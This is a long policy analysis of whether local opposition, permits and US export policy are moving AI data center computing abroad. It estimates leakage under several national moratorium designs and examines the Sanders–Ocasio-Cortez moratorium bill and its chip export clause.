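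To see how far this could reach, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and worth $360 billion. They presented the study, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. To find the projects, they asked an AI search tool in mid-2024 whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", checked the results by hand, and searched further where the tool found nothing clear. They recorded who ran each project or provided its cloud services, and used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

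| Operator's home | All projects | Share of investment | AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Elsewhere | 22% | 11% | 17% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects but most of the expensive ones. They accounted for about 75% of the investment in projects whose operator the researchers could identify, so the real American share outside China is probably higher than 48%.

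The study probably also missed many ordinary commercial sites, because the researchers searched for sovereign projects, which usually have government backing. Amazon or Microsoft could open a data center in Frankfurt without anyone calling it sovereign. The data also end before the 2025 Gulf deals. These gaps may leave out American operators, but the researchers acknowledge that they also have little information about China, where American operators are rare.

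Richardson and colleagues then estimated that the US government could claim authority over about 76% of the world's computing. They added the 54% located in the United States to 48% of the remaining 46%. But the 54% comes from a count of hyperscalers' data centers, which is a poor guide to AI computing. Using Epoch AI's shares of 75% for the United States and 10% for China, and the study's 56% for AI projects elsewhere, gives about 83%. Epoch AI's ownership figures also support a high number, since five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing, including what they own abroad.

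A legal claim is weaker than control, because the operator must also obey the host's law. Richardson and colleagues expect that the US government would often have to negotiate with the host. The US government would also need new laws or regulations to impose most of the duties they suggest.

US control over a site can depend more on who runs it than on who owns it. At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate them, so US officials could order those two companies to stop a training run. At a data center that Humain runs for Saudi customers, there may be no American company to give orders to. The US government would then depend on the terms of the export licence and on Humain's need for more chips.

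### The threat to tax building abroad

The tax that President Trump threatened on November 20, 2026 would be a much blunter measure. At a White House news conference, he first said the government would not allow companies to build data centers in other countries, then said they could, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". He gave a strategic reason, that "China will take all of them", and said the administration would block a planned data center in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

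Trump linked the threat to domestic opposition to data centers. In the same remarks, he urged Americans to welcome the centers and make the companies pay their communities, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Towns would have more leverage to ask for money if companies could not easily go abroad.

Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, points out that the Constitution gives the power to create taxes to Congress, not the president, and Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress to act. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms, so from January 2027 a bill will need their support. Some may like taxing technology companies but not bringing more of their facilities to places that have just voted against data centers. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports,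 so Congress could not simply tax chips as they leave an American port.

Trump could restrict building abroad more easily through export controls. In November, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on five countries almost overnight, and it could do the same to Finland or end the exemption for American companies in Malaysia. Either step would let officials refuse a project outright. It would also reverse the administration's policy, since Commerce had announced the exemption, which makes it easier for American companies to build in Malaysia and Brazil, four days before Trump's remarks.

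*Trump Threatens a “Tremendous Tax” on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that five stocks fell as investors reacted to the threat. Ina Fried of Axios noted that even companies that build in the United States often need sites abroad, so a tax without exceptions would hit ordinary cloud services as well as relocated AI training. No bill or order to introduce the tax appears to have followed by early December.

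A tax on building might also miss Stargate UAE, because G42 is building it and OpenAI will only use it. Unless the tax also covered renting, other American developers could avoid it by renting data centers that foreign companies build and own. The computing would still go abroad, but foreign companies would own more of it, and they are harder for the US government to control.

### Cutting off a host

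The strongest American threat against a host is to stop selling it chips. Few buyers have a good alternative. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. Chinese companies such as Huawei sell AI chips too, but China itself is short of advanced ones. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have them made abroad.

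Cutting off a host country's supply of new chips would shrink its share of the world's AI computing gradually but quite fast. If the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the host's share falls by 70% in one year and by 91% in two. A government that seized an American data center would therefore have a valuable asset for perhaps two or three years before it became outdated.

That is too slow to stop someone from stealing model weights or spending a few months training a new model. Export controls also don't let US officials switch off chips that a foreign company already has. They can order an American operator to stop, but the host may have enough engineers to restart the site without that company.

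The threat of restricting chips would weaken if the United States used it often. CNAS warns that heavy restrictions push even allies to look for computing that the United States does not control, while China invests in a rival supply chain. American chipmakers would also lose sales. These harms are easier to justify when the goal is to keep chips from China's military than when it is to keep a data center in Ohio instead of Finland.

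Refusing export licences also would not provide power for the chips in the United States, and Nvidia could sell them to another customer, in Texas or in any country still open to exports. The controls in force in late 2026 allow most of these sales. A wider ban, such as the export clause in the proposed national moratorium, would block more of them.

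## Have US and European restrictions moved AI computing abroad so far?

American restrictions have probably moved very little AI computing abroad so far. Developers cancelled many projects in 2025 and 2026 after local opposition, but no developer is known to have rebuilt a cancelled project in another country, and the American share of the world's new AI computing has risen. European restrictions have moved some projects, mostly to other parts of Europe. It is still early, because most of the American cancellations are less than a year old and a data center takes longer than that to build.

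### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a project that a company built abroad after a government blocked it at home. Europe has at least one case close to this, in which Amazon chose London after Ireland's grid operator halted new connections in Dublin. There is no known American equivalent.

A fall in the home country's share of new computing would be weaker evidence, because many other things affect that share. But it would reflect cases where one company gives up a site in Ohio and another installs the chips in Malaysia, which tracking individual companies would miss.

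The claim that restrictions are driving AI computing abroad rests mostly on statements by politicians, analysts and newspapers. No public filing to investors appears to name American permits as a company's reason for choosing a foreign site. Such a filing would be strong evidence of motive, because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads its investors.

### The Gulf deals came before the backlash

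The UAE and Saudi Arabia made their main agreements in May 2025, before most of the American backlash against data centers. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the energy news site Heatmap, counted six projects that developers cancelled over local opposition in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The largest cancellations came in 2026, and New York's moratorium began only that July, so local opposition on the scale of 2026 can't explain the Gulf agreements.

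Power shortages and slow permits are older and could explain more of any move abroad. In late 2024, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that both were pushing companies to build in other countries. Regulators had just rejected a deal to supply more power from a nuclear plant to an Amazon data center, and Meta had reportedly abandoned a site because a rare bee species lived nearby. The article cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that AI data centers worldwide would need 130 GW more power by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30 GW. The forecast compares global demand with American supply, but even three-quarters of that demand would be more than three times the expected American increase.

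However, the same article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed building data centers in the UAE and turned to American sites only after officials in Washington objected. If he could switch to American sites, a lack of them was probably not the main reason for the talks.

Between those talks and May 2025, American policy towards the Gulf changed more than conditions for building in the United States did. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The timing of the Gulf deals fits the change in export policy better than any change in local permits.

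### What else explains building abroad

Much of the reason for Stargate UAE was financial. G42 is probably paying for both the buildings and the chips, so OpenAI would have had a reason to accept even if every American county welcomed data centers. Diplomacy also mattered, because the UAE offered investment in the United States and weaker ties with China in return.

Local customers explain the ordinary cloud sites better than the restrictions do. Transformer listed Amazon's $5.3 billion plan for Saudi Arabia among the deals that followed from American constraints, but Amazon designed those data centers partly for customers who must keep their data in the kingdom, a purpose that sites in the United States could not have served. The article also mentions a fourth UAE data center for Equinix, an American company that rents space to many customers, and the first three presumably had local tenants.

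Some companies probably also wanted protection against delays at home. This motive is the closest to relocation, but it doesn't always lead to it. If a company builds a data center in Abu Dhabi in case its Texas one is delayed, and the Texas one opens on time, the company has added computing abroad without losing any at home. Leakage occurs only if the American site is delayed and the foreign site replaces some of the missing capacity.

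### Counting the cancelled projects

Three trackers follow American data centers that meet local opposition. Their recent totals appear in Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026):

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Projects | Value | What it counts |
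|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | January to September | – | $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | – | $130 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae | July to September | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 | $130 billion | Contested |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |

Heatmap Pro's count is the most useful for studying relocation because it separates cancellations from delays and covers the longest period. It is still rough, since its third-quarter total is twice Relae's and a few giant projects could account for the difference.

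The total could be too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. If the others were just as large, the true figure would be around $430 billion. It could also be too high, because a developer can announce a $20 billion campus without spending much. Heatmap counts projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition, and some of these would have failed anyway for lack of money or customers.

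The trackers also have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. Heatmap Pro is a paid service, and Data Center Watch sells its quarterly reports (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Their customers want to know about political risk, so the reports are more valuable when the risk is greater. This may influence what the trackers include, but it is no reason to think the counts are false.

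The projects that developers cancelled in 2025 had at least 4.7 GW of demand, and Heatmap values them at less than the $130 billion of projects cancelled in the third quarter of 2026 alone. As a rough conversion, the same value per gigawatt would put the 2026 total of $260 billion at more than 9 GW. Cancellations since the start of 2025 therefore total about 14 GW, nearly as much as the IT power of all 96 sites that Epoch AI follows.

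The United States did not necessarily lose 14 GW of computing. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026. The fall in power requests to AEP Ohio also suggests that many announced projects are speculative.

### Where the cancelled projects went

A small sample of projects that stopped in 2026 shows how hard it is to trace where the planned computing goes. The best known is the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which would have covered 22 million square feet next to a Civil War battlefield. The county approved the rezoning in December 2023, but the Virginia Court of Appeals later voided it in a dispute over public notice. One of the two developers, QTS, ended the project and dropped its appeal in July, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s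 future* (2026).

QTS and its partner, Compass, build data centers and rent them to other companies. Companies that might have rented space in the Digital Gateway had years of warning and could rent elsewhere without announcing any connection to the failed project. QTS's next site would therefore show little about where the computing went.

Amazon is easier to track because it owns its chips. It scrapped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia, and the site is to become housing and other buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. Ehsan (2026) values the plan at $427 million in *Amazon Just Walked Away From a $427 Million Data Center Plan*. If that covered the buildings but not the servers, it would have paid for about 40 MW at European construction costs, or 4% of the IT power of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon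 could install the same chips at its other American sites without anyone outside the company noticing.

The largest plan in the sample, a $19.2 billion AI campus in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, may never have produced any computing. Energy Storage Solutions dropped it as the county discussed a two-year moratorium, but TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) lists investor concerns and delays among the reasons, as well as local resistance. The project equals 30% of Relae's total for the quarter, so counting it or leaving it out can change the result considerably.

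Smaller developers dropped their data center plans. In Raleigh, North Carolina, an applicant withdrew a request that would have allowed a data center of about 100,000 square feet, according to ABC11's *Raleigh data center proposal withdrawn after community opposition* (2026). WSB-TV's *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026) reports that the owner of a site near Atlanta now plans to build homes there. A local developer with one piece of land is unlikely to start again in Abu Dhabi, but the company that would have rented the data center might go there.

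Another project stopped for commercial reasons. Crusoe, which developed OpenAI's site in Abilene, paused a data center in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google, according to Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had "paused" a plan*. Even an experienced developer can have a site without a tenant, so a cancelled data center does not always leave a customer looking for space.

None of these developers is known to have named a replacement site, at home or abroad. The computing may have gone to another state or been delayed, or the projects may never have had any computing to move. Six projects are far too few to rule out relocation, particularly since five belonged to companies that would have rented out the space. But if moving abroad were a common response, at least one large developer would probably have said so, because threatening to leave would help it in its next negotiation.

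Local governments seem to expect data center projects to move only a short distance. After Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a similar measure when developers approached nearby towns but not Harpersville itself. Data Center Watch lists several such bans that were passed before any local proposal. As these bans spread, developers have to look further away for an alternative site.

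Texas has also become less open to data centers. *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* (Huff, 2026) reports that Diode Ventures dropped a project in rural East Texas in July 2026 because Governor Greg Abbott had become stricter about data centers in such areas. Abbott then ordered an audit and a statewide pause in grid connections, which Heatmap describes as a moratorium. Heatmap's cancellation figures leave out some of the projects that these orders have stalled. If the pause lasts, developers that other states turn away will lose their most obvious alternative, and some may look abroad.

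### The American share of new computing

The US share of new AI computing has risen so far, whereas relocation would lower it. Epoch AI estimates that the United States accounts for 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. If the 72% includes those six months, the US share of additions before 2026 was only about 67 to 70%, because so much of the total was added in those six months.

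Data center capacity in the host countries has grown quickly from a very low base. Johor's grew from 94 MW in 2023 to 1,110 MW by mid-2026, or about 400 MW a year. If all of that had powered the latest AI chips, it would have added about 0.5 million H100-equivalents a year. The first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus will add another 0.25 million when it opens. Together, these additions equal only 2 to 5% of the 15 million to 35 million H100-equivalents that the United States probably gained in 2026. Singapore's restrictions also contributed much more to Johor's growth than American ones did.

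The rising American share shows only that earlier restrictions did not cause a large move abroad. Companies had chosen sites for most of the chips delivered in early 2026 before that year's cancellations began. Most American projects due in 2027 are already under way, while those planned for 2028 and later are more exposed to new rules, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027*. If the 2026 backlash does reduce the American share, the fall might therefore not appear until 2028.

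The evidence of delay is better than the evidence of relocation. In February 2026, the data firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 GW of capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, although a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). That figure includes projects in host countries, so a company that leaves the United States to save time may still have to wait.

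### Google's plans in Finland

Google's project in Finland is the strongest candidate for a relocation from the United States. On September 9, 2026, Google announced that it would spend at least €13 billion (about $15 billion) there in 2027 and 2028. It plans to build data centers in Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala and expand its site in Hamina. Five days later, President Trump wrote that Google was going to Finland only because it found American permitting too difficult, and asked the company to reconsider, according to Kaleva's *Trump* (2026). This is probably the Finnish data center project that Trump threatened in November to block.

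Google has given other reasons. The sites will run services such as Gemini, Search, Maps and YouTube and support AI development in Finland and the rest of Europe, according to Telecompaper's *Google invests EUR 13 bln in Finnish data centre and infrastructure*. Google's silence about permits is weak evidence that they played no part, because the company would be unlikely to tell Finland that it was a second choice or tell an American president that US permits had driven it away. Trump's claim is no stronger, because he wanted Congress to speed up permits and offered no evidence of Google's motives.

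Google bought a former paper mill in Hamina, Finland, in 2009 and turned it into a data center, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). Finland therefore suited Google long before Americans began voting against data centers. Google's new sites are in the north of the country. Digi.no's *Google investerer 140 milliarder i datasentre i Finland* (2026) notes that winters there are cold, which makes cooling cheaper.

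Power is another good reason to build in Finland. Google has a 22-year agreement for electricity from the Loviisa nuclear plant and is backing 629 MW of new wind farms and a 94 MW battery, according to *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such agreements take many months to negotiate, so Google must have started negotiating well before New York's moratorium in July. The shortage of grid power in the United States could still have influenced the decision, since it predates the moratorium.

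Finland may also be drawing projects from elsewhere in Europe. Developers who face long grid queues in Frankfurt or Dublin can serve the same customers from Finland with only slightly slower responses. Such moves would leave the EU's total unchanged, because Finland is a member. Even if the whole investment had been relocated from the United States, it would come to about $7.5 billion a year, less than 1% of what the largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

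### The other Nordic countries, India and Latin America

Finland has attracted many other companies. Dozens of data centers are under construction and around 100 more are planned, according to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026). ServerNews lists a 165 MW site for the American chip company Cerebras and a further €1 billion from TikTok, which wants to keep European users' data there. TikTok's project has nothing to do with American permits. Cerebras may have chosen Finland because of them, but it may equally want to serve European customers.

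The Finnish government thinks it no longer needs to subsidize this growth. A lower electricity tax for data centers ended in June 2026, and in September the government dropped a replacement that would have cost about €30 million a year. Finance minister Riikka Purra said that Finland's appeal did not depend on tax subsidies. She also had a budget to balance, but Google still announced its investment eight days later. Finns have begun to worry about the grid and electricity prices, so the country may become less welcoming.

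Norway also offers cheap hydropower and a cold climate. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a Stargate site near Narvik, in the north, with an initial capacity of 230 MW. It presented the project as computing for Europe. OpenAI has since cut back its plans for Stargate sites outside the US and the UAE. If American restrictions were forcing it abroad, it would more likely have expanded those plans.

In India, the large American commitments also came before the 2026 backlash. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for the country that December. India has hundreds of millions of internet users, so both companies would need computing there anyway. A planned gigawatt-scale hub could also train models for the rest of the world, and the tax holiday for foreign companies makes that more attractive. India therefore has more room than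 the Gulf for future American projects, though construction there is slow.

A shift of data centers to Latin America is still mostly a prediction. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that technology companies may look there for a more compliant environment. In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced a letter of intent for a site of up to 500 MW in Argentina. The letter does not commit either company to build, and it came before most of the American cancellations.

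### Who says that computing is leaving

Analysts who report a move abroad usually describe plans or pressures. AGSI argues that American opposition and power shortages are pushing Silicon Valley to "explore offshoring", and cites Brookings' view that a meaningful share of future capacity could go abroad. Both forecasts are plausible, but they could be true even if no project has moved yet.

Host countries also benefit from the idea that Americans are running out of options, and a country that wants tenants for a 5 GW campus has good reason to encourage it. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026), published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, presents uncertainty about American policy as a possible advantage for Gulf technology companies.

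American supporters of faster construction also have an interest in warning that computing will move abroad, because a real danger of losing it strengthens the case for federal help at home. The Institute for Progress campaigns for easier permits, and its researcher Tim Fist told Transformer that the United States could probably build only a few 5 GW data centers by 2030. Konstantin Pilz, who worked for a group concerned with American technological competitiveness, warned in the same article that China could steal models more easily from sites abroad. They may still be right about power, but the American share of computing has risen since then, which suggests that the power shortage has not yet driven much computing away.

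Developers can threaten to leave when negotiating with a council over taxes or noise. They also have reasons to stay quiet about a real move, particularly since Trump threatened to tax companies that build abroad. Threats and silence are therefore both poor guides to whether developers are moving, and decisions about where to install chips deserve more weight.

### A range for leakage to date

If only chips already running in early December 2026 count, leakage from American restrictions is close to zero. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi was still in commissioning, and Google's Finnish spending does not begin until 2027. A more useful estimate includes projects that companies have committed to but not finished:

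| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Projects cancelled, January 2025 to September 2026 | 14 GW | 14 GW |
| Projects that developers would otherwise have built | 6 GW | 6 GW |
| Part rebuilt elsewhere in the United States | 3 GW | 4.5 GW |
| Computing prevented at home | 3 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Computing added abroad because of the cancellations | 0 GW | 0.4 GW |
| Leakage rate | 0% | 27% |

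The second row assumes that 43% of the cancelled capacity was serious, because that share of power requests remained after AEP Ohio began charging for them. The high case for computing abroad includes a quarter of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, the 50 MW that Humain is providing for an American customer, and a quarter of Google's investment in Finland. That investment would buy about 0.4 GW at Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt.

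The one-quarter shares are guesses at how much of each project was a response to local opposition in the United States, and they are generous, because both projects have other good explanations. Counting all of Stargate UAE and Google's Finnish sites would raise leakage to nearly 100%, but it would assume that neither company would have built abroad without that opposition, which is hard to believe given the dates. Leakage is most likely below 10%, since no cancelled project is known to have moved abroad.

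The weakest part of the estimate is the share of cancelled capacity that developers rebuilt elsewhere in the United States. The estimate uses a half to three-quarters, but the sample of cancelled projects gives no firm basis for any figure. If developers rebuilt 90% in other states, the net loss at home would be only 0.6 GW, and the high case for leakage would be 67%. If they rebuilt nothing, the high case would be 7%. The amount of computing that moved abroad would be the same in both cases, at most 0.4 GW.

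No comparable estimate is possible for Europe, because nobody appears to publish a full count of the projects that its restrictions stopped. Data Center Watch began to cover European opposition only in 2026. In Frankfurt, the long wait for a grid connection often leaves no cancelled project to count, because a developer that knows about the queue may never apply.

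## What does relocation mean for attempts to slow AI?

A national US moratorium would probably slow the growth of the world's AI computing for several years, because other countries could not prepare enough sites with power to make up the difference quickly. The longer it lasted, the more computing would move abroad. A ban on chip exports could prevent most of that movement, but China would then build most of the world's new AI computing.

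### Scarce chips or scarce sites

An AI data center needs both chips and a site with power. Whichever is scarcer limits how much computing the world can add, so the effect of a government blocking a project depends largely on whether chips or powered sites are scarcer.

If chips are scarce and other places have powered buildings waiting for them, blocking a 500 MW site in Ohio achieves little. The chips go to the next buyer, and the world gains the same amount of computing. If powered sites are scarce, the chips meant for Ohio have nowhere to run until someone finishes another site. The leakage rate then depends on how much extra capacity other countries can offer:

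L ≤ (extra powered sites available abroad) / (computing prevented at home)

Suppose other countries have room for an extra 1 GW. If the United States blocks 0.5 GW, all of it could move abroad, and L could reach 100%. If the United States blocks 15 GW, at most 1 GW of it could move, so L can't be more than 7%. A small restriction can therefore leak completely, while a national one leaks only a little at first. However, most of the computing that a small American restriction blocks probably moves to another US state instead of abroad.

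Powered sites currently seem to be scarcer than chips. Up to half of the data centers due worldwide in 2026 could be late, large gas turbines are nearly sold out through 2028, and Johor has almost no vacant space. A national moratorium would make sites much scarcer, because it would block new data centers in the country that receives about three-quarters of the world's new AI computing. Chipmakers would then have far more chips than their customers could power.

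China is the main exception, because it is short of advanced chips rather than power. If an American moratorium left Nvidia with unsold chips, the company would have a strong reason to seek permission to sell more of them to China. Leakage to China would therefore depend more on export licences than on construction.

### Three versions of a moratorium

A worked example shows how much the design of a moratorium matters. The numbers are round and illustrative. Without any restriction, the United States adds 15 GW of AI data centers a year, China adds 2 GW and all other countries add 3 GW. These proportions are close to recent shares of new AI chips. The total of 20 GW is also plausible. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which would buy nearly 18 GW at home and abroad at Stargate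 UAE's cost per gigawatt.

The moratorium lasts three years and stops all American additions, including projects already under construction. There are three versions:

- **The United States acts alone.** Other countries outside China add 1 GW more than they otherwise would in the first year, 3 GW more in the second and 6 GW more in the third.
- **The United States also bans chip exports.** Other countries lose 2.5 GW of their usual 3 GW a year and run the rest on smuggled or Chinese chips. China loses 0.5 GW of its 2 GW because it can no longer buy Nvidia's weaker chips.
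- **The main hosts adopt the same moratorium, with no export ban.** They give up 2.5 GW a year of their own. Countries that stay out build an extra 3 GW over the three years, and China carries on as before.

| Over three years | US alone | With chip export ban | Matched by main hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented where the moratorium applies | 45 GW | 45 GW | 52.5 GW |
| Change in other countries | +10 GW | −9 GW | +3 GW |
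| Leakage rate | 22% | −20% | 6% |
| Net cut in the world's new computing | 35 GW | 54 GW | 49.5 GW |
| Still built worldwide | 25 GW | 6 GW | 10.5 GW |
| China's share of what is still built | 24% | 75% | 57% |

Without a moratorium, the world would add 60 GW over the three years, and China would build 10% of it. All three versions greatly reduce the total but raise China's share. Leakage is negative in the version with the export ban because computing falls abroad as well as at home. That version makes the largest cut and leaves China with its largest share. If China stopped building along with the hosts in the third version, the world would add only 4.5 GW.

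The effect of a US-only moratorium depends mostly on how fast other countries can build, and the 10 GW assumed here is a high estimate. The UAE and Saudi Arabia will probably complete no more than 1 GW a year between them before 2030, so most of the extra capacity would have to come from countries such as Canada, the Nordic countries, India and Malaysia. Even if other countries added 20 GW, the world would still have 25 GW less than without the moratorium.

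Exempting projects already under construction would weaken the moratorium. American additions would continue for about a year while other countries prepared to build more. If the first year's 15 GW went ahead and the extra building abroad stayed the same, the moratorium would prevent only 30 GW at home. Leakage would rise to 33%, and the net cut would fall from 35 to 20 GW.

### How leakage grows with time

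If the moratorium lasted longer, hosts would finish more power stations, train more workers and sign more tenants. Suppose that the United States still acts alone and that the extra building abroad reaches 10 GW in the fourth year and 15 GW in the fifth:

| Year | Extra computing abroad that year | Leakage that year | Leakage since the start | World shortfall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GW | 7% | 7% | 14 GW |
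| 2 | 3 GW | 20% | 13% | 26 GW |
| 3 | 6 GW | 40% | 22% | 35 GW |
| 4 | 10 GW | 67% | 33% | 40 GW |
| 5 | 15 GW | 100% | 47% | 40 GW |

By the fifth year, other countries build as much capacity as the moratorium prevents that year. But the world still has 40 GW less than it would have had without the moratorium, which equals two years of normal additions. So a moratorium can cause a delay even if all new computing eventually moves abroad.

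The delay would shrink after the moratorium ended. American companies could build at home again, while the hosts would still have the workers and suppliers to add an extra 15 GW a year. With enough chips and customers, the world could make up the 40 GW in less than three years. Similarly, Johor kept growing after Singapore resumed approving data centers.

Two years' less computing would also set AI progress back by less than two years, because developers would keep the chips they already had and continue to improve their methods. They could move chips from serving customers to training new models, which would cost them revenue, but a company worried about falling behind might accept the loss.

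### What is a delay worth?

People who want to slow AI mostly want time to make it safe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a short delay could be very useful now that models are capable enough to study properly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. He argues for slowing the development of new models but does not propose doing so by stopping data centers.

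The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses while its computing keeps growing, and counts both the risk of keeping the current AI in use during the pause and the change in risk afterwards. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the measure of total risk during the pause and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. A later pause keeps a more dangerous AI in use, and one that starts after about month 13 raises risk overall.

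This result doesn't transfer easily to a data center moratorium, because the saving depends on computing continuing to grow during the pause. In the model, if computing doesn't grow, a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds risk. According to the paper, an early pause could also be harmful if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress, since the developer would catch up faster afterwards.

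*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that a month of delay is worth more later, when more capable AI could do more of the safety research. A long moratorium suits this aim poorly because it limits computing most in its first years, and relocation abroad undermines it most in its last ones.

Another danger is that companies could buy and store chips during a moratorium, then install them quickly when it ended, causing a sudden jump in AI progress. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements that leave a lot of computing idle. Storing chips is expensive, though, because they lose value as better ones come out every year, and chipmakers would probably cut production before customers stockpiled many.

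### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

The most detailed proposal for a national moratorium is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

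The bill applies to sites of any size that develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also applies to data centers of more than 20 MW that either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack of servers or use liquid cooling. Racks of Nvidia's latest chips draw about seven times the 20 kW threshold, so the bill would cover practically any new AI data center. It would not cover an air-cooled cloud data center with racks below that threshold, unless the center ran AI at scale.

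Companies could not start or continue building or upgrading these sites, so a half-finished campus would stay half-finished, as in the worked example. The ban on upgrades would also stop owners from adding a lot of computing by replacing old chips in existing buildings. But the bill doesn't limit the use of existing data centers, so OpenAI or Anthropic could keep training new models in them.

The moratorium has no end date and would end only if Congress passed laws that met certain conditions and expressly lifted it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, prevent job losses and share the wealth of AI companies with the American public. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Affected communities could reject them.

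Congress could take many years to agree on all of this, so leakage from the bill is harder to limit than leakage from a one-year pause. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

In June, Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) noted that the bill had little chance in the Congress that ends in January 2027. Its prospects have improved since Democrats won both chambers. Frank Pallone, who could chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, threatened a nationwide moratorium unless AI gets guardrails (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026). On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats also called for one (News From The States, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

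Some Republicans agree. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a moratorium after his party's losses in the midterms, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The committee's current chairman, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed, as Patteson and Merino (2026) report in *Daily on Energy*. President Trump wants more data centers in the United States and would probably veto the bill. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

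### Would the export clause stop the leak?

The bill would also restrict chip exports, which could keep computing from moving abroad. As soon as it became law, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips and products containing them to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover hardware for AI data centers or for other large-scale training or use of AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the clause as a way to stop a global race to build dangerous AI.

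Other countries would have to match the laws that would end the moratorium, which the United States has not passed itself. No country appears to have close to all of them, so the ban would at first cover almost the whole world, including Britain, Finland and Japan. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would find the labour conditions particularly hard to meet because they don't allow independent trade unions. Much would depend on how strictly Commerce interpreted "comparable".

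The export ban could also outlast the moratorium. After Congress allowed construction again at home, Commerce would still have to refuse chips to countries without similar laws. That would give companies a strong reason to build in the United States and host governments a strong reason to change their laws. If enough governments did, the result would be closer to the third version in the worked example.

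**Chips already abroad** would stay in use. About 18% of the AI computing added since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, and the clause bans transferring chips within those countries but not continuing to use them. American developers could try to rent these chips by outbidding local customers, which would help the developers keep growing without adding to the world's computing. If new construction nearly stopped, the chips would also stay important for much longer than usual.

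**Chips made outside the United States** would probably be covered, because the bill takes its definitions from existing export law, which already applies to them. Commerce could therefore stop TSMC from sending Nvidia chips from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. Read literally, the clause might also stop a Taiwanese factory from handing finished chips to a server maker in Taiwan, because Taiwan has no comparable laws either. Commerce would have to decide how the ban applies to the supply chain.

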